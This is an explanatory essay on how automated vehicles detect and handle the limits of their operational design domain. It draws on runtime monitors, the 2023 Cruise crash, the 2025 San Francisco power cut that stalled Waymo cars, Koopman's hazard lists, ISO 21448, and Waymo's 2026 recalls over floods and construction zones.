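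A manufacturer can include a proof in its safety case, as Krook and colleagues propose, but the ODD it files with the regulator would not supply all the proof's assumptions. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the guidance on safety cases under Regulation 185, corrects a passage that treated behaviour as part of the ODD, on the grounds that an ODD does not define traffic behaviour. The shuttle's approved ODD could therefore omit how close to the shuttle a pedestrian might step out, which its proof has to assume.

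## How does a vehicle detect that it is leaving its domain, and what can it do then?

European rules require an automated vehicle to recognise when it reaches the limits of its ODD. To do this, the vehicle keeps estimating its current operational domain from sensors, maps and weather feeds, and a program called a monitor compares the estimate with the ODD.

According to *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, a safety case is complete only if it ensures that the system will not exit its ODD. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats exits as inevitable on open roads and sets out a safety argument for what happens next, using automated trucks that run between depots as its example. The vehicle has to estimate each condition correctly, the monitor has to recognise the exit, and the exit has to trigger a suitable manoeuvre. A wrong estimate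 is enough to make the later steps fail. If the shuttle's rain gauge reads 2.3 mm per hour when the true figure is 2.8 mm, the monitor will let the shuttle keep driving even though the rain exceeds its 2.5 mm limit.

### Turning a written ODD into a runtime check

Comparing the estimate with the ODD is the easiest part to automate. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates an ODD and a current situation, both written in YAML, into SMT-LIB, the input language of SMT solvers. These are programs that search for values that make a set of logical and arithmetical conditions true. The tool then runs a solver called Z3.

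Their example is a parking-assistance system. It supports parking lots that are longer than 12 m and on a curve. It excludes lots that have a puddle or snow on the surface and also lie on the hard shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. As a formula, the ODD is

(length > 12 ∧ curve) ∧ ¬((puddle ∨ snow) ∧ (shoulder ∨ partly in lane))

The current situation is a snow-covered lot on a curve, 13 m long and on the shoulder. The first bracket is true, but so is the excluded combination, so the whole formula is false. Z3 returns UNSAT (no values satisfy all the conditions at once), which means the vehicle is outside its ODD. Under this formula, snow alone does not exclude a lot. If the developer meant to rule out all snow, the rule is wrong, and a reviewer can see this more easily in the formula than in nested YAML.

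Engineers can also run the solver without a current situation to check whether any situation satisfies the ODD. If none does, the ODD contradicts itself, and a safety proof based on it is worthless.

Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 tests that compare the tool's translations with the expected output. They also checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against one ODD with six variables and another with 1,000, starting a fresh solver for each situation. The total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, which suggests that a monitor making one check a second would not slow down over 5,000 checks, or about 83 minutes. Whether the monitor is fast enough for a moving vehicle depends on how long a single check takes.

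If the surface sensor fails and the situation contains no entry for the surface, Z3 can set it to dry and return SAT, which shows only that the vehicle may be inside its ODD. To establish that the vehicle must be inside, the monitor should use Z3 to search for a situation that fits the known values but lies outside the ODD, and let the vehicle continue only if Z3 finds none.

Conditions may also hover around a limit. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a system that is outside its ODD whenever network delay exceeds 250 milliseconds. If the delay varies around that figure, the system rapidly leaves and re-enters its ODD. Engineers can prevent this by setting separate thresholds for leaving and re-entering. The shuttle might stop when rainfall reaches 2.5 mm per hour and restart only after it has stayed below 2 mm per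 hour for ten minutes.

### Conditions that the vehicle has to infer

A vehicle can measure its speed with wheel sensors and its position with satellite navigation, but it has to infer other conditions from indirect evidence. Wheel slip reveals how much grip the road offers only once the tyres have begun to slip. Cameras can show a police officer's raised hand, but the vehicle still has to work out whether the officer is stopping it or waving to a colleague. Shakeri notes that a vehicle may have sensors for only some attributes of the operational domain, so it may not detect some conditions at all.

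Fog is especially difficult to handle because it degrades the sensors that have to detect it. In *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun (2022) tested a simulated car that used camera images to estimate the distance to the vehicle in front. While the car followed its lane at noon, the average error was 0.14 m in light fog and 0.80 m in heavy fog. Sun accepted a condition only if the error was below 0.2 m and the car broke its safety rules less than 5% of the time, which admitted light fog and excluded medium fog. The simulator supplied the fog's density, but a real car might have to estimate it from the same degraded images.

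A monitor that shares the vehicle's perception can fail at the same time as the system it checks. Suppose perception and the monitor each miss a hazard once in 100 encounters. If their errors are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 encounters, but they may both miss it once in 100 if the monitor relies on the same faulty images.

Sun addresses this by using other evidence. One version of the monitor compares the lane markings and landmarks that the car detects with those on a detailed map. A Bayesian network then combines any mismatch with failure rates from earlier tests. This helps when the cameras are wrong, but the map can be wrong too.

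Even a perfect ODD monitor would miss the gaps that Ryan and McDermid describe between a written ODD and what a neural network can handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car developed for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's ODD, but a rare European sign may be inside it and still missing from the training data.

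Developers can add an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs that differ from the training data. A detector that is itself a neural network needs its own training and safety evidence. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out of their method because each would require another ODD.

Assumptions about behaviour need separate monitors, because an ODD may not mention behaviour. In *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems through Design-time Verification*, Aniculăesei (2024) argues that hazards can arise without any fault in the system, because an assumption about the environment no longer holds. A monitor that checks only the safety requirement cannot detect this. Aniculăesei therefore derives further monitors from the assumptions themselves, and evaluates the approach on a hospital service robot and on software that estimates a car's speed.

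The shuttle's contract, for example, assumes that nobody steps out less than 9.5 m ahead. If someone steps out 7 m ahead while the shuttle is slowing for a stop, the shuttle may not hit them, but the assumption has still failed. The operator could count such events to estimate how often the assumption fails. The count would not protect that pedestrian, who is already in the road when the monitor reacts.

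### How much warning the vehicle needs

Suppose a car is driving on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h), its ODD excludes fog, and its sensors detect a fog bank 150 m ahead. It will reach the fog in 150/30 = 5 seconds. To give the driver ten seconds to take over, as under UN Regulation 157, the car would have to detect the fog from 30 × 10 = 300 m away.

The car can gain time by slowing down. If it brakes at 4 m/s² for five seconds, it covers 100 m and slows from 30 m/s to 10 m/s. The remaining 50 m then takes another five seconds, which gives the driver the full ten seconds. At 10 m/s the car can also stop within 12.5 m, so it can still stay out of the fog if the driver does not respond. At its original speed, it would need 112.5 m to stop at the same rate of braking, so it would have to start braking within 1.25 seconds of detecting the fog. However, a car travelling at 36 km/h on a motorway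 is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

Earlier information would avoid the hard braking. A weather feed that reports fog 2 km ahead gives the car 67 seconds before it reaches the fog, though a regional feed may miss a small fog bank. A lower speed limit in the ODD also helps. At DRIVE PILOT's 2024 limit of 60 km/h, the car would cover only 167 m in ten seconds.

If the car does not detect the fog, it drives on. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes a system in this state as still able to drive but no longer able to carry out a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. The problem may go unnoticed until something else goes wrong, and whether the vehicle can then stop safely could depend on luck.

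### Restricting the domain after a fault

A vehicle can also leave its domain because the vehicle has changed. For instance, a camera may fail on a clear day, making conditions unsafe that were safe a minute earlier. *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (Colwell, University of Waterloo thesis, 2018) proposes that the vehicle keep a copy of its ODD in software and shrink it to match its remaining capabilities. The vehicle can then continue within the smaller domain, and needs to stop only if it is outside that as well.

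*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes a design by Colwell and colleagues. Health monitors report the state of the vehicle's components to a manager, which determines the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the vehicle is within them, and a supervisor selects a response, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

Suppose a fault cuts the distance at which the motorway car can detect a stationary obstacle from 150 m to 60 m. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s² on a dry road, the highest speed v from which it can stop in time satisfies

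0.5v + v²/12 = 60

so v is 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. On a wet road, with braking of 4 m/s², the limit is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The car can therefore continue to a garage at a lower speed instead of stopping on the motorway. In the terms of Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, such a car is fail-degraded, because it still provides its function but with reduced performance. A fail-operational car would keep its full performance despite the fault.

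Colwell's implementation on a research vehicle shows that the idea can work, but not how much safer it makes the vehicle. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) supports the general approach. It concludes from earlier studies that engineers should not treat a vehicle after a fault as simply working or not working, partly because safety depends on when and how the vehicle stops.

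Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, graded its responses in a similar way. An investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator lists five "degraded states", of which the last is a total loss of the primary driving functions. The others are:

| State | Type of fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless, but needs servicing | Carry on until the end of the shift |
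| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter driving limits if necessary, then return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts safe driving or fallback at risk | Pull over to a safe place and park |
| 4 | Partial loss of the primary driving functions | Slow down gradually on the secondary system and stop away from junctions |

State 2 comes closest to Colwell's proposal. All these responses depend on the vehicle detecting that something is wrong with it. In Cruise's most serious collision, the vehicle had no relevant fault.

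### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian and the other vehicle, but its software did not account for the possibility that they might collide. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

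Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to a wrong estimate of the pedestrian's position. After an impact, the software used object tracks from just before it to determine which part of the car was hit. Just before this impact, the lidar (laser) sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car. It treated side impacts as less severe than frontal ones, so it responded by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map.

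The software needed her position, but its check on the collision relied on the same tracking that had just lost her. Recognising her as a person would not have helped, because the software responded to every object other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the car into a degraded state. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

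Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the investigators did not mention environmental conditions as a factor either. A monitor that checked only weather, location and whether components were working would probably have detected nothing wrong.

Koopman stresses that a minimal risk condition does not necessarily carry the lowest possible risk. He wants a vehicle that has been in a collision to locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. He also thinks a brief wait for remote staff is justified, even if it holds up traffic. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged the company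 to make them pull over so quickly.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company said a car with the updated software would have remained stationary in the same situation. Cruise had stopped operating by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waiting for remote staff is a good policy only if they can answer quickly. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that videos showed several Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

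Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The company introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller power cuts. In this larger one, many cars sent requests at once, and a backlog built up. Waymo acknowledges that the delays added to congestion in some cases.

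A backlog like this can grow quickly. If 60 requests a minute reach a centre that can answer 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last to join will wait 15 minutes. These figures are illustrative, because Waymo has declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo emphasises that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Both figures can be right, since one car may cross many junctions before it stalls, but the number of successful crossings doesn't show how long stalled cars blocked the road.

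Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark traffic lights, so the lights alone did not take them outside their domain. But the cars could not get remote help promptly, because the wait depends on how many other cars need help at the same time. A car cannot measure this demand with its own sensors, so the remote centre would have to send it the expected waiting time. Remote driving, in which a person steers the car from a distance, similarly depends on the mobile network. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) warns that gaps in coverage can break the ODD for remote driving into "islands".

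Waymo could make prompt remote help a condition of its ODD, but a city-wide power cut would then push hundreds of cars out of their domain at once, all needing somewhere to stop. During the actual power cut, Waymo paused the service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun sending its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests to remote staff, but it also makes the cars rely more on their own perception at those junctions.

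## Why might a boundary fail to exclude interactions nobody modelled?

Suppose the driverless shuttle is on its route on a dry afternoon when a passer-by steps into the road after a minor accident and starts directing traffic. The light, rain, speed and position are all within their limits, so the shuttle is inside its ODD. But its environment model may not include civilians who direct traffic, in which case the shuttle's exchange with the passer-by is an unmodelled interaction.

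The argument that an ODD boundary cannot keep such interactions out has four steps:

1. An ODD mostly describes conditions, while many hazards come from behaviour.
2. Unusual events can happen inside any geographic limit.
3. The taxonomy behind the ODD may lack the attribute that matters.
4. People may behave differently because an automated vehicle is there.

Much of the support for the idea that a boundary can fail to exclude unmodelled interactions comes from *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019). When Koopman announced the paper, he wrote that making validation of self-driving cars tractable takes far more than "geo-fencing", or confining them to a mapped area.

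### Koopman and Fratrik's lists

Koopman and Fratrik accept that developers usually make validation tractable by restricting the environment. Their complaint is that typical ODD descriptions are too simple. US government guidance from 2017, for example, named road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". In their own experience of autonomous vehicle projects, the "other" constraints were numerous and hard to list without significant experience. They sort everything a developer has to validate into four categories:

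| Category | Examples from the lists |
|---|---|
| ODD | Slope, glare, lanes that change direction by time of day, social norms, how current the map is |
| Objects and events | Parades, funeral processions, draft animals, cargo spills, low-flying aircraft, civilians directing traffic, attempted carjacking |
| Manoeuvres | Turning, parking, refuelling, going through a car wash, moving to a new area |
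| Fault management | Overloading, insects smashed on a sensor, out-of-date maps, gaps in the training data |

Koopman and Fratrik list 8 entries for the ODD, 17 for objects and events, 4 for manoeuvres and 21 for fault management. Taking one entry from each list also gives 11,424 combinations, though some are redundant because, as they acknowledge, their categories overlap. One entry, on human interactions, covers everything from an ordinary pedestrian crossing to a carjacking.

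For each combination, the developer has to show that the vehicle can handle it or declare it out of scope. Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because a large fleet meets unlikely events often. If something happens on one trip in 100,000, a shuttle that makes 40 trips a day encounters it about once in seven years, but a fleet of 1,000 encounters it about every two and a half days.

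Koopman and Fratrik call their own lists "almost certainly incomplete" and say that getting every item right would still not establish safety. They welcome the fact that many vehicles can avoid some of the items by adopting limited ODDs, but they argue against relying on a map boundary alone.

### Conditions, behaviour and events

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which covers hazards that arise without any fault in the vehicle's electronics, distinguishes conditions from behaviour in the same way as ISO's standard for specifying ODDs. Its examples of events include a tree falling on the street 50 m ahead, which is part of a scenario rather than the ODD.

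Some sources define the ODD more broadly. The ODD vocabulary from AVSC, an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, has sections on road users and on roadside objects that move. Koopman and Fratrik's ODD list includes traffic laws, social norms and how road users customarily negotiate with each other. The shuttle's developer could therefore write "pedestrians cross only at marked crossings" into the ODD. This would not help much, because the shuttle could detect a violation only when someone crossed elsewhere.

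A geographic limit does rule out some events. A 3 km route through a town is unlikely to have a herd of cattle on it, and a survey can establish that it has no level crossing. Other events can happen on any street. The operator can cancel the service for the day if the town announces a parade, but a cargo spill happens without notice.

An unusual event inside the ODD is also not a hazard if the vehicle can handle it. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) wants US regulators to test for this, after NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Manufacturers would identify situations in which emergency directions or temporary conditions conflict with the ordinary rules, then demonstrate what the vehicle does in each and what it does when its confidence drops. I think this would catch many of the events on Koopman and Fratrik's lists.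 Civilians who direct traffic have been on a published list since 2019, so a developer who leaves them out of the model today has overlooked a known problem.

### Attributes missing from the taxonomy

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a machine-learning system has fundamental difficulty recognising a safety-relevant feature that its training did not capture. If the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, the system may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It may also treat the yellow tape around an emergency scene as harmless plastic.

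A restrictive definition excludes everything it does not list, so it would arguably put yellow clothing outside the shuttle's ODD. But a monitor can only check attributes that its software represents, so if none of them concerns clothing, the shuttle will keep driving.

Adding attributes only partly solves the problem. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* reports that engineers have no guidance on how much detail an ODD should contain. Too much detail also defeats the purpose of restricting the domain, because each new attribute multiplies the number of cases to check.

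Engineers can also miss an attribute because it is on a different list. When Koopman posted the ODD list online and asked what it had missed, a reader suggested opportunities for malicious exploitation. The full paper includes attacks, but under events and fault responses, so an engineer who worked only from the ODD list would not find them.

Software can search for some of the gaps. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates scene layouts, runs them in a simulator and flags any in which the navigation software violates its safety limits. Because the system describes layouts with discrete symbolic coordinates instead of detailed images, it can discover a dangerous arrangement of obstacles that nobody had thought of, but not the problem with yellow clothing.

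### People who adapt to the vehicle

The claim that automated vehicles change other people's behaviour has the least evidence behind it. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, a newsletter article, predicts that pedestrians will learn to cross in front of robotaxis wherever they like because the vehicles always give way, that cyclists will stop checking before they merge, and that delivery drivers will double-park in front of robotaxis.

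The shuttle's safety argument could weaken with no change to the shuttle or its ODD. If residents learn that the shuttle always brakes, and the rate at which someone steps out too close rises from one trip in 10,000 to one in 2,000, the developer's upper limit on the collision rate becomes five times higher. Recordings from before the launch would not show this increase, so the operator would have to keep counting how often people step out too close.

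Automated vehicles can also interact with each other in ways their developers did not plan for. If one robotaxi gets stuck, others may follow it into the same street. Koopman and Widen suggest a rule that keeps robotaxis off a road where another has just got stuck.

### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). A vehicle can be dangerous even when every component works as designed, because the specification is incomplete or the technology has limits. The standard calls a circumstance that exposes such a weakness a triggering condition. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway.

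*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A child running out from between parked cars is a known hazardous scenario for the shuttle, which its developer can analyse directly. Developers cannot analyse unknown hazardous scenarios this way, so they have to show statistically that the residual risk is low enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) describes this division between explicit evaluation and statistical testing. ISO suggests 16 methods for estimating the residual risk. When testing or analysis reveals a new hazardous scenario, it becomes known and the developer can deal with it.

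Restricting the function is one way to deal with it. ISO lists "functional restrictions" among its safety measures, along with modifying the system and handing over control. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, also include restrictions among the measures for a motorway system they analysed with an earlier version of the standard.

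A restriction can remove hazards that nobody has discovered. If the shuttle stops running at dusk, it avoids every hazard that arises only in the dark, including those no engineer has thought of. This is the best argument for narrowing an ODD when the environment is poorly understood. But the shuttle is still exposed to unknown hazards that can also occur by day.

A boundary can also fail because nothing enforces it. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Designing and Assessing Vehicle Safety Functions with a Use Case Approach*, developers can respond to a hazard by documenting a limit to the ODD, for instance in the user's manual. Such a limit is only declared, and drivers can still use the system outside it. ISO classes it as misuse if a driver switches a system on outside the ODD given in the manual, even if the vehicle has no location check to prevent this. But ISO also treats reasonably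 foreseeable misuse as a possible triggering condition, so the developer still has to analyse what happens when drivers ignore the manual.

Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can find enough of the unknown hazards before release. Their worry is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a large share of the risk comes from a great many hazards that are each very rare. Compare two streets where a vehicle meets some unknown hazard once in 1,000 trips:

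| | Street with few hazards | Street with a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different hazards | 10 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each | Once in 10,000 trips | Once in 10 million trips |
| Different hazards met in 10,000 test trips | About 6 | About 10 |
| Risk left after fixing those | About 37% | About 99.9% |

On the second street, the test programme finds more hazards but achieves almost nothing. Excluding a class of road user could remove thousands of those hazards at once, which testing cannot do.

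Koopman and Widen prefer the approach of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, which requires developers to keep measuring safety and fixing problems after deployment. ISO 21448 also covers monitoring in service, but Koopman and Widen object that it presumes the vehicle is acceptably safe at initial release. They would also remove the words that limit a safety case to "a given environment". Developers could then no longer dismiss a hazard by declaring it outside the ODD. The vehicle would need an acceptable response wherever it was, even if that response was only to stop.

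### Assumptions that cover events nobody named

A safety proof does not need a list of every possible event if a general assumption covers them. The shuttle's contract assumes that nobody steps into the lane less than 9.5 m ahead. If the developer changes "nobody" to "nothing", the same proof covers a fallen tree, a draft horse or a parade, as long as the sensors detect an obstacle. ISO's tree, at 50 m, is well beyond the 9.5 m limit.

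Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the method of IEEE 2846, the standard on "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, to recorded traffic. They defined high-level driving scenarios, identified the relevant quantities of motion, assessed which mattered for safety, and expressed their assumptions as numerical bounds. Engineers can build such bounds into a formal safety model and verify it. A companion guide, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), covers how to choose the values, update them as a scenario unfolds, and check them against the safety model's resulting behaviour.

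It is difficult to decide how cautious to make the bounds. At 25 km/h on a wet road, the shuttle takes 0.5 + 6.94/4 = 2.2 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3.4 m in that time. To allow for anyone suddenly walking into its path, the shuttle would have to keep 3.4 m away from everybody on the pavement. If people walk 1 m from its path, they can reach it in 0.67 seconds, and the shuttle would have to slow to 2.4 km/h. If they might run at 3 metres per second, they can reach its path before the brakes act, so the shuttle could not stop in time at any speed.

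In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found a similar trade-off in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model that gives provably safe following distances. Allowing for the worst case may severely restrict what the vehicle can do, and in some situations safety cannot be guaranteed.

IEEE's word "foreseeable" is a compromise that lets the shuttle run at a useful speed, because it may assume that someone walking along the pavement will normally carry on. If that person turns, the contract no longer holds. According to the summary on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee overall safety in all scenarios.

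A general assumption about motion also doesn't settle whether the shuttle should stop. If the passer-by is directing traffic, the shuttle may stop, hit nobody and satisfy its contract, yet block the ambulance the passer-by was trying to let through. Koopman and Widen would add rules for such cases, but someone has to think of each one. One example is a rule to pull out of the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software calculates.

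### Fences and platform doors

An enforced boundary keeps excluded conditions out with fences, access control or other means. A software geofence only partly enforces a boundary, because it keeps a shuttle on its route but does not keep anyone else off that route.

Many driverless metro lines run in tunnels or on viaducts and have doors along the platform edge, which normally open only when a train has stopped behind them. The engineers do not need to predict whether a passenger might jump, stumble or go after something they dropped on the track, because the doors keep out all passengers and so also exclude behaviour nobody has imagined.

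*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report by researchers in robotics and formal verification, finds that most deployed autonomous systems work within substantial constraints. For example, a maintenance robot for solar farms works on a fenced site where interaction with people is not a main concern. Household robots, by contrast, have to deal with adults, children and pets. The report says such constraints are often "deliberate and appropriate engineering choices" that make a system feasible, safe and certifiable, but warns that they leave a gap between a realistic demonstration and the full complexity of the world.

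Enforcing a boundary replaces an assumption about people with one about equipment. On a railway, instead of assuming that nobody runs onto the track, the model assumes that the doors are closed and intact, which a sensor can check before each train moves. This assumption can also fail, because someone may leave a gate open or climb a fence, and maintenance staff have to go inside. Controlled sites also change. A group at the workshop scored case studies from several fields and expected moderate change in all of them, though the report stresses that the scores are subjective.

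### Sorting the shuttle's hazards

The shuttle's equivalent of platform doors would be a fence along all 3 km, with gates at the stops and junctions. The table compares this fence with the declared ODD.

| Hazard | What removes it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness and low sun | Declared boundary | The operator can work out the times in advance |
| Forecast snow or heavy rain | Declared boundary | The operator can cancel the service |
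| An announced parade | Declared boundary | The operator can cancel the service |
| A child who runs after a ball | Enforced boundary only | The shuttle cannot stop in time if the child is too close |
| A cyclist who swerves into the lane | Enforced boundary only | The ODD permits cyclists, and a ban on paper would not keep them away |
| A passer-by who directs traffic | Enforced boundary only | It can happen at any time on an open street |
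| Residents who learn to step out in front | Enforced boundary only | The habit develops after the ODD is approved |
| A sudden downpour | Neither | The forecast missed it, and a fence does not stop rain |
| A tree that falls across the route | Neither | It can fall over the fence |
| A mural that the network mistakes for a bus | Neither | Nobody knows about the error until it happens |
| A passenger who falls ill | Neither | The hazard is inside the shuttle |

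Most of the danger to pedestrians is in the rows that need enforcement. But a continuous fence would cut the town in two and confine the shuttle to a closed route, like a small railway.

Partial enforcement may be more practical. Suppose the town puts railings along the pavement, with gaps only at ten crossings. The shuttle could run at 25 km/h beside the railings and slow to 14 km/h near each gap. From that speed it could stop within 4 m on a wet road. If each slow stretch is 30 m long, this adds about half a minute to the trip, plus the time spent braking and speeding up. The developer would still have to assume that nobody climbs the railings and that nobody at a gap steps out less than 4 m ahead of the shuttle.

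## What does the record of restricted robotaxi services show?

Waymo's robotaxis operate without a human driver in mapped parts of selected US cities, on streets where access for other people and vehicles is not controlled. The limits of their ODD, like those of the shuttle, are therefore mostly declared. The cars crash less often than human drivers do, but according to Waymo's recall filings, they have handled some floods, roadworks and police signals badly.

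### Crash rates compared with human drivers

In a 2025 paper in Traffic Injury Prevention, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared crashes of the company's cars with those of human drivers in the same areas, on the same types of road. The study covered the 56.7 million miles that the cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. The cars' crashes came from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

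Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Injury crashes of this kind were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and airbag crashes were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types in the study was significantly more common.

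Waymo's own figures are similar. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* quotes reductions of 80% in injury crashes and 91% in serious ones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites a more recent claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

This is good evidence that a restricted service can be safer overall than human driving, but the study covers too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had fewer than one fatal crash over the same distance. Waymo can also take its cars off the road in bad weather, while the human figures include people who drove through storms. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the software and its restrictions. That combined effect is what matters to a passenger, but an engineer can't use it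 to determine how the software would perform in the conditions Waymo avoids.

A low average crash rate also doesn't prove that the cars are safe in every condition in the ODD. If they crashed 85% less often than humans on 999 of every 1,000 miles, and 50 times as often on the remaining mile, their overall crash rate would still be 80% lower.

Crash statistics also omit dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones and closed lanes in 2026, but the company reported no collisions in these events, so they do not affect its crash rate.

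### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That day the company restricted its service when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall.

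A recall in the United States is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and the cars do not have to return to a garage. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can remotely change the software or service area of every car. This recall covered the 3,791 vehicles that could have made the same mistake, whether or not they did.

Waymo said the defect was in how its cars responded when they detected a possibly impassable lane. On faster roads, they might slow down but not stop. Assuming the shuttle's reaction time and wet-road braking, a car at 40 mph needs about 49 m to stop. Waymo did not say how far ahead the car detected the water, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had room to stop.

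Waymo narrowed the ODD as an interim remedy, using weather-related controls and updates to the cars' maps to change what it calls the "approved scope of operation". It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

The restriction replaces a condition that the cars handled badly with one that staff can check in advance. Staff cannot know which lane will be under water, but they can look up a forecast and a list of roads that tend to flood. But the restriction also keeps cars off many roads that turn out to be passable, and it does not cover a burst water main in dry weather. A car that meets such a flood still has to stop, so the restriction reduces the need for better software but does not remove it.

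### Construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Also in April, Waymo's cars began driving into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. One car drove past signs that closed a ramp on 11 April, and there were five more such events on 19 April. All the roadworks had been planned. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. This chronology comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which does not specify where the restriction applied. According to The American Bazaar (2026), it applied only in Phoenix.

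On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a neighbouring lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, mentions a couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone that month while police chased it. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that none of the 13 events in April and May led to a collision or an injury.

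Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive themselves on freeways. New software, which Waymo began to install on 16 June, was supposed to make the cars:

- recognise construction zones more reliably;
- give those zones more weight against other hazards;
- slow down when they might already be inside one.

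The company also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks earlier and to give cars more remote help if they entered a roadwork zone. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, argues that a company with safety as its top priority would have started investigating on 11 April, without waiting for more incidents. Waymo has not disclosed whether it did. The cars in a fleet of thousands run much the same software, so if one makes an error, others are likely to repeat it in the same situation.

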